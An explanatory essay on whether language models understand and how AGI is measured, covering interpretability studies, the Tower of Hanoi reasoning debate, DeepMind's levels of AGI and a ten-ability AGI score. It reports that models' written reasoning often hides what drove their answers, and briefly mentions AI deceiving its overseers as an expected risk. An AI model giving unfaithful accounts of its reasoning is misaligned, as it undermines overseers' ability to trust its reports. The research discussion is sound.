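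In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced similar steps in a working chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into components that often match recognisable concepts, and followed how these influenced each other. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had combined two facts instead of recalling a stored answer. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, components for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The model therefore planned ahead, although it produces only one token at a time.

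These experiments are evidence that the model understands in the practical sense, because its answers depended on the relevant facts in the right way. But they are selected cases, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The results also would not persuade Searle, because he could do the model's arithmetic by hand without knowing that some of the numbers represented Texas.

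### Whether written-out reasoning is real reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations did not always match what it did. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can be misleading in the same way. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a hint inserted into a question changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, though it could still help the model reach it.

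In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles to test how much it helps. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of *n* pieces, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, with limits on who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

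The researchers compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek that wrote out their reasoning with versions that didn't. On easy puzzles, the versions without written reasoning did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, written reasoning clearly helped, which suggests that it contributes to solving them. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. A model that could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi might fail within four or five in River Crossing, perhaps because it had seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training.

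Lawsen (2025) soon published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the chatbot Claude Opus. It showed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. It also argued that long solutions run into output limits, and that models sometimes stop early to keep an answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

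The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and Apple removed them from a revised version. The main result did not change, because models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimated that the limit would begin to matter at 12 or 13 disks, but Apple found that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed at around 8 disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. In River Crossing, however, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the puzzle's difficulty did not depend on length alone.

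Accuracy can drop suddenly on longer tasks without a breakdown in reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time but 255 moves only 8% of the time. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that real errors are not independent. It proposes that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until the model produces a wrong token. The paper's two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, but failed completely in one case.

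Checking each step should solve the problem if random slips are its only cause. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gave every move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi to a separate model call and repeated each call until one answer was several votes ahead. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake. If each call is right 99% of the time, a lead of four votes is enough in theory to finish the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Because the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, the result is stronger evidence of reliable execution than of planning.

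The same method worked less well on Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that errors there were concentrated in a few positions, where o4-mini and GPT-5.2 gave a wrong move more than half the time even when given the strategy. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the votes share. Letting the models look several moves ahead helped, and o4-mini then solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, up from 11. Different models failed at different positions, so the difficulty came from each model's own tendencies rather than from the puzzle. These consistent errors are the best evidence for Apple's view that the models do not simply follow a method they have been given.

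Newer models fail at harder levels than older ones did. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both still failed at the hardest levels of many kinds. The researchers treat the sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but their own formula for compounding errors predicts a sharp drop anyway. They also counted any formatting mistake as a failure. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are now well behind the strongest available models.

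Apple's results show that models can explain a method correctly and still carry it out unreliably without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different task, in which models had to work out the next term of a long logical formula. Even leading models became much less accurate as the formula grew, but not when they could write and run code. This does not make the models' reasoning an illusion in general. A model that solves an open problem such as Navier–Stokes cannot be copying the solution from its training data. Apple's team also did not test people on the puzzles, and someone who understands Tower of Hanoi perfectly could easily make a mistake while working through 1,023 moves in their head.

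Chatbots can usually run code, so their performance with tools is the better guide to what they can do. Apple's researchers excluded tools because they wanted to test understanding, and they cited the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding anything. But Searle's argument applies equally to a model working without tools. If the argument is sound, a model that correctly wrote out all 1,023 moves would understand the puzzle no better than one that ran a program to solve it.

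## DeepMind's levels of general intelligence

DeepMind's levels of AGI rate an AI system by how well it performs compared with skilled adults, and over how wide a range of tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the scale in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). One of them, Shane Legg, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. They set aside Searle's question of whether a machine has a mind, because researchers have no agreed way to find out. They also rejected the Turing test, which in practice often shows how easily people are fooled.

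### The principles behind the scale

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine earlier definitions of AGI. They judged a system by its capabilities, not the processes behind them, so an AGI need not think like a person or have experiences. They also required an AGI to do its tasks well, not just attempt many of them, so they did not accept Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI.

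The scale covers cognitive tasks, which need no body, and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but the scale does not require them. The tasks should also be ones people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them, because laws and customs can prevent people from using a capable system. Finally, the group wanted a series of stages, like the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold.

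### The levels and the chatbots of 2023

Each level sets a minimum standard of performance. The examples in the table are the ones that Morris and colleagues chose in 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
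| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional, originally "virtuoso" | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A narrow system has to reach the threshold on only one task or a small set of tasks, while a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. A general system may be much better at some of them, so a Competent AGI could play chess at a superhuman level.

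In September 2023, the group rated the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI. The chatbots matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple code, but on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, they did no better than level 1. The group thought that most earlier definitions of AGI best fitted Competent AGI, which no public system had reached. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI, and OpenAI's charter definition is closer to Exceptional AGI.

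Users can get worse results from a system than its rating suggests. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as expert because it drew better pictures than most people can. But they thought it might be only competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best results.

### The separate ladder of autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and AI divide the work. At level 0, a person works without AI. At level 1, AI is a *tool* that handles small parts of a task, such as checking grammar, under a person's full control. At level 2, it is a *consultant* that does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when someone asks. At level 3, it is a *collaborator* that shares the work and the goals equally with a person. At level 4, it is an *expert* that leads while a person gives guidance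 or does parts of the work. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous *agent*.

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. A school might ban even a very capable AI from an exam. The group expected that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and in 2023 it listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible. OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, and says the model can install and test software autonomously. People are handing over whole tasks to a model that may be well below the exceptional level overall. The group had partly allowed for this, since an uneven system can be given more autonomy on the tasks it does best. Researchers measure autonomy separately, for example by the length of task a model can finish on its own.

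### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented a different scale to its employees in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the stages from an internal document:

1. Chatbots, which can converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

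According to PYMNTS, a reasoner should match a person with a doctorate, and an agent should be able to act for a user over several days. OpenAI placed itself at stage 1 and believed it was approaching stage 2.

DeepMind's levels rank systems by how well they perform across many tasks, while OpenAI's stages rank them by the kind of work they can do. The stages also combine ability with autonomy, which DeepMind treats separately. They don't specify how many subjects a system must cover, so one that helped invent things in only one field could count as an innovator. Systems could also reach the stages out of order. Models that help prove new theorems already aid invention, whether or not they can do ordinary work unsupervised for several days. Fortune (2024) noted that DeepMind's scale does not include doing the work of an organization, and asked where superintelligence belongs on OpenAI's.

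### Placing a model of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra is a good model to place on DeepMind's levels because results have been published for it on many kinds of task. Its best field is mathematics, where it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI also released two new results on the gaps between prime numbers along with the model. Very few people could match these results, so Astra is probably at or above the exceptional level in mathematics.

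In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it grows faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Since people had failed to settle the question for 80 years, the model's performance on it was superhuman in DeepMind's sense. But success on one problem does not show how often a model fails on others. Astra's 98% is better evidence of consistency, though it comes from problems whose answers were already known.

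Working mathematicians also use these models, so the evidence extends beyond a few famous results. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to compare a model's mathematics with its other skills. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into this one number. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score is

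1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and if the benchmark's slope is steep, a little more capability raises the score a lot. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. According to Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI*, a score for mathematics or software engineering keeps the same estimates of difficulty and slope but recalculates the model's capability using only that field's benchmarks.

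Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in most generations of Claude. Epoch AI estimates that the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress. Epoch changed its method in November 2026, so these scores should not be compared with later ones.

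The index compares models with each other rather than with people, so it cannot assign a model a DeepMind level. If all models were bad at some kind of work, the index would rate that work as difficult, and the shared weakness would not make any model's profile look uneven.

Comparisons with people show a much larger gap. The Center for AI Safety tested AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and computer-aided design. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in mid-2026 that the best agent's work was at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. A median professional's work should be at least as good as another professional's about half the time, so the agent was well below the competent level on these projects, unless the professionals were unusually good.

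Astra also falls short on office work, though it was not the agent in that test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average score of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

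A general system also needs metacognitive skills, and the results on those are mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests whether models admit when they don't know a fact. When Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a false answer 51% of the time instead of admitting it didn't know, compared with 92% for its predecessor. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, though newer models may do better.

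### What "most tasks" means

Astra is far above the competent level in mathematics and probably below it on long projects, so its overall level depends on what "most tasks" means. Morris and colleagues did not settle this, writing that a system should pass "the majority" of a future benchmark but also that they expected the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%.

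To see how much this matters, suppose that one model is tested on three lists of tasks. The top half of the table gives the share of tasks in each list that the model performs at each level. Its rating is the highest level that it reaches or exceeds on the required share of tasks.

| | Balanced list | Mostly mathematics and coding | Mostly long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 20% | 30% | 10% |
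| Expert | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Competent | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Emerging | 30% | 20% | 55% |
| **Rating if "most" is over 50%** | Competent | Expert | Emerging |
| **Rating if "most" is 75%** | Emerging | Competent | Emerging |
| **Rating if "most" is 90%** | Emerging | Emerging | Emerging |

On the balanced list, the model is at least competent on 20 + 25 + 25 = 70% of tasks. That is enough for Competent AGI if that level requires only a majority of tasks, but not if it requires 75%. The model's rating ranges from emerging to expert across the table, even though its abilities are the same in every column and row.

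If a majority of cognitive tasks is enough, Astra is plausibly a Competent AGI, because many such tasks are short and self-contained, the kind models do best. If the required share is 90%, it is probably still an Emerging AGI, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023, despite the enormous difference between them. Both placements are uncertain because hardly any of these results show where a model ranks among skilled adults.

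A model's level also depends on how its work is divided into tasks. Writing a market report could count as one task, or as twenty smaller ones such as finding a figure or drawing a chart. A model may do nearly all of the small tasks well and still produce a report that no client would accept, so it would get a higher level if the small tasks were counted separately.

### Choosing the tasks and the people

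There is no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately did not propose one, and suggested a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding. Builders of broad benchmarks have since disagreed about what to include. Some choose fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call this a mistake, because they expect most of the revenue from the most advanced models to come from a few fields. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When the benchmark was released, the best model scored only 12%. In a later round, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering, so it would rate lower on a list with more programming.

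Choosing the tasks also involves a judgement about what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts the DeepMind scale among definitions that start from seemingly neutral aims, such as giving researchers a common language. But the scale is meant to use tasks that people value, and people value different things. Software companies would probably choose different tasks than nurses would.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized the scale in 2025 for sorting every system into one of two columns, narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality instead. This would help classify a system that is good at all office work but cannot learn a new game, since it fits neither column well.

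The human comparison group is just as uncertain. In research mathematics, "skilled adults" could mean everyone with a mathematics degree or only specialists in the relevant field. A model at the 99th percentile of the first group might be near the median of the second. Morris and colleagues also left open whether the comparison group should have tools, including AI. If it does, the standard rises whenever the tools improve, and a chatbot could be compared with people using the same chatbot.

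### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system cannot be general in itself, but only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a rule for how likely each task is to come up. Let *μ* be this distribution, and let Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) be the performance of system *A* on task *τ* with a budget *B* of time, computing power and other resources. One of Majumdar's measures of generality is the highest performance *θ* for which

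P(Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*, with *τ* drawn from *μ*.

The formula gives the highest standard that the system meets on all but a share *δ* of the tasks. A DeepMind rating has the same form. In the invented example, *μ* varies across the columns and *δ* varies across the last three rows. The formula has no value unless both *μ* and *δ* are specified, which is why Majumdar calls unqualified claims about AGI undefined rather than false.

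Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the task distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI if it introduces what Majumdar calls a cliff set, a group of tasks on which performance drops sharply. The risk depends on what counts as a small change. Replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the share a system passes by at most one percentage point, so only a system close to the threshold is at risk. Changing every task slightly, for instance by rewording it, could lower the share to almost nothing.

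Majumdar argues that two common definitions of AGI fail for similar reasons. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and are good mainly at what their surroundings prepared them for. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, since no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If the definition covers only a limited set of problems, then what counts as AGI depends entirely on which problems are chosen.

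### The case for a rough scale

The argument from task distributions is a good reason to distrust a bare statement that a model "is AGI", but it is a weaker objection to DeepMind's scale, which covers only cognitive tasks that people value. This distribution is vague but sufficient for many comparisons. On any sensible list of tasks, Astra would rank above the ChatGPT of 2023, and a chess program would not count as general. The levels only rank systems, so they can be useful without an exact threshold, much as people can rank schools without agreeing on the precise weight of each subject.

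Morris and colleagues intended the scale partly for discussing risk. They expected Expert AGI to displace many workers, and they expected the danger of an AI deceiving the people in charge of it to arise mostly at the exceptional and superhuman levels. A government could prepare for job losses before anyone had settled whether a given model was at the 85th percentile or the 90th.

They also answered critics who can always find another task a model fails, as Walsh predicted people would with Astra. Individual people are also inconsistent across tasks, yet they count as generally intelligent. If testers keep adding tasks and the system keeps passing most of them, the remaining failures eventually become too unusual to matter in practice. That answer does not yet cover Astra, because the tasks in question, such as designing a building or producing an animation, are ordinary paid work.

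For uneven systems like this, the group recommended that developers publish the mix of levels with each model. A reader could then learn that a model is exceptional at mathematics but less than competent at long design projects, which is more useful than a single label such as "competent" or "emerging". Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first step and breaks general intelligence into separate cognitive abilities.

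## A score built from ten mental abilities

DeepMind's levels don't specify which tasks a general system has to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It divides thinking into ten abilities, taken from the psychology of human intelligence and worth 10% each. A system that masters all ten scores 100% and counts as an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

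The score leaves out physical skills, autonomy and economic value. Economic value is excluded because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it shows the ten abilities only when prompted.

### The ten abilities and two models' scores

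The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits, for example, can usually repeat a long list of words, so psychologists treat both tests as measures of working memory. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with narrow abilities such as repeating digits at the bottom, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

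Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities for machines. Each score in the table is out of 10.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
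| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
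| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-5 still missed 43 points, and its largest single loss was all 10 points for storing new memories. A model that was perfect at everything else but could not store memories would score 90%.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score does not describe today's chatbots. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4, running in a harness, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

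The totals are also less exact than they look. The definition describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed benchmark, so that people can always use the best tests available. Anyone can grade a model by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals.

### How the tests work

Four of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that determines the missing shape. An AI gets the puzzles once as pictures and once as descriptions in words, and can earn up to two points for each version. It earns nothing for scoring below the median person, one point for scoring between the median and the 90th percentile, and two for scoring higher. GPT-5 earned two of the four points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and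 Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles in words than in pictures, so the lost points may reflect weak vision more than weak reasoning.

An AI can earn another point by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards without being told the rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 did not earn this point.

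To test memory storage, a tester gives the AI something new to learn, such as a 3,000-word story, a set of faces with names, an invented cipher, or a preference for always using the Oxford comma. The AI then has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. Afterward, the tester starts a new session, turns off external tools such as internet search, and asks the AI to explain the plot, name the faces or use the cipher. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned no points on any of these tests.

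Retrieval concerns what a model already knows. Six points are for fluency in tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in 60 seconds. The other four are for not making things up. One question is about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never campaigned. Both models earned four of the six fluency points and none of the other four. GPT-6 Astra might still lose points here, because when it fails to give a correct answer, it gives a false one about half the time.

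A score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents mastery of everything they test, not just a college degree. They set human thresholds on some tests but give no total for a group of real adults, so it is unclear how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

### Working around a missing memory

A chatbot's network doesn't change while people use it, so Khoja and Hiscott describe it as having a kind of amnesia, starting afresh with every new session. Chatbots can work around this limitation in three main ways.

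One is a long context window, which lets a model work with a whole codebase or months of email at once. But long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and the model may overlook things in them. The window also fills up. Someone who listens to speech for eight hours a day at 150 words a minute hears 72,000 words a day, or roughly 100,000 tokens. At that rate, speech would fill a million-token window in about ten days, and video would fill it much sooner.

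Another is search, which reduces made-up answers and gives the model access to facts newer than its training. It can also find an old conversation if the software has saved the text and the search picks out the right part.

The third is to save notes for later sessions. A chatbot with notes can retrieve a user's address a year later, but only if it identified the address as worth saving when the user gave it.

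Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts and search "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that neither can replace a memory that keeps learning from experience. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead judges a system by what it can do, not how it does it. Under this approach, testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of whether it stores memories in the network or in a file.

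DeepMind's approach is more reasonable for simple recall. If a chatbot gives the right phone number after a week, it has remembered the number in the sense that matters to its user. The objection is stronger for skills, because notes can pass on only what someone has put into words, and a person who has spent a year in a job has picked up many habits and judgements that they could not easily write down. Even the memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* are partly ambiguous, because they ban external tools but do not say whether a product's own notes are external. A grader who allowed those notes would probably give current chatbots some of the ten points.

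Most of the memory changes that companies described in 2026 were to these workarounds. OpenAI's compaction of long conversations and Anthropic's "dreaming", which tidies saved notes, help with longer projects but leave the network unchanged. In March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* noted that many systems still learned only during training or within their context. In July, Epoch AI found that models struggled to learn from experience in a board game, which suggests that the workarounds had not yet solved the problem.

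Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's other weaknesses but thought lasting memory would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half of the points for memory storage, because losing five points on any one ability would keep its score from exceeding 95%.

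### What an average hides

Adding up ten equally weighted scores gives their average, or arithmetic mean. Very different systems can have the same average. The table compares three invented systems, with each ability scored out of 100.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: ten abilities at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Jagged: five at 100, five at 20 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
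| One missing: nine at 66.7, one at 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For the jagged profile, this gives (100⁵ × 20⁵)^(1/10) = √(100 × 20), or about 45. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which gives 10/(5/100 + 5/20), or about 33.

Each formula assumes something different about how abilities work together. The arithmetic mean treats them as interchangeable, so a gain in mathematics makes up for an equal loss in memory. This suits a system that gets many separate jobs, each needing one ability. The geometric mean suits a job that needs all of them. If a task has ten steps, each testing a different ability, and the scores are independent chances of success, the chance of completing the task is the product of the scores. The harmonic mean suits a job with ten equal stages where the scores are speeds,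 because slower stages take up more of the total time. Taking only the lowest score assumes that a mind is limited by its weakest ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and combines these formulas into one score. They all belong to a family called generalized means,

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

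where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The arithmetic mean has *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean has *p* = −1, while the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5 from 58%, the total in an earlier set of scores, to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

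Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The replacement value is arbitrary, and it greatly affects the results. If it were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the coherence score about 36%, although hardly anyone would notice the difference between a memory that scores 1% and one that scores zero.

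Improving a model's weakest ability also raises its coherence score sharply. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%.

Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for the coherence score, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales. The better argument is that abilities depend on each other. A person who forgot everything each night could not run a long project, however well they reasoned. But few tasks need all ten abilities. A model can produce an important proof without hearing music or remembering last week, so a formula that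 lets one zero collapse the overall score is also misleading.

### Objections to equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. The weights greatly affect the scores of systems with uneven abilities. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three kinds of memory had the larger weights instead, it would score 44%.

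The weights of individual tests can also seem odd. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth 1%, the same as planning. Speed as a whole is worth 10%, as much as reasoning, although it depends partly on the hardware. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore recommends measuring speed separately from mental ability. Hearing is also worth 10%, but deaf people can be highly intelligent, and DeepMind's researchers say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

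The same problem occurs inside each ability. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech but zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Fourati shows that a geometric mean within each ability would reduce this score to almost nothing and, with the original weights, cut the reasoning score from 70% to 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

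### The g factor in people and machines

Psychologists derived Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from people's test results, but machines' abilities may be related in other ways. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains this.

To measure *g*, researchers can find the weighted combination of test scores on which people differ most, called the first principal component, and calculate its share of the total variation in scores. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, that share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. Five tests that correlate at 0.5, for example, give (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%. In people, the share is usually 40 to 60%. This does not prove that a single mental capacity causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson argued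 in 1916 that tests could correlate because each uses many small mental processes and shares some of them with other tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. The main analysis used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and 19 models that had scores on all five. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than it does in people.

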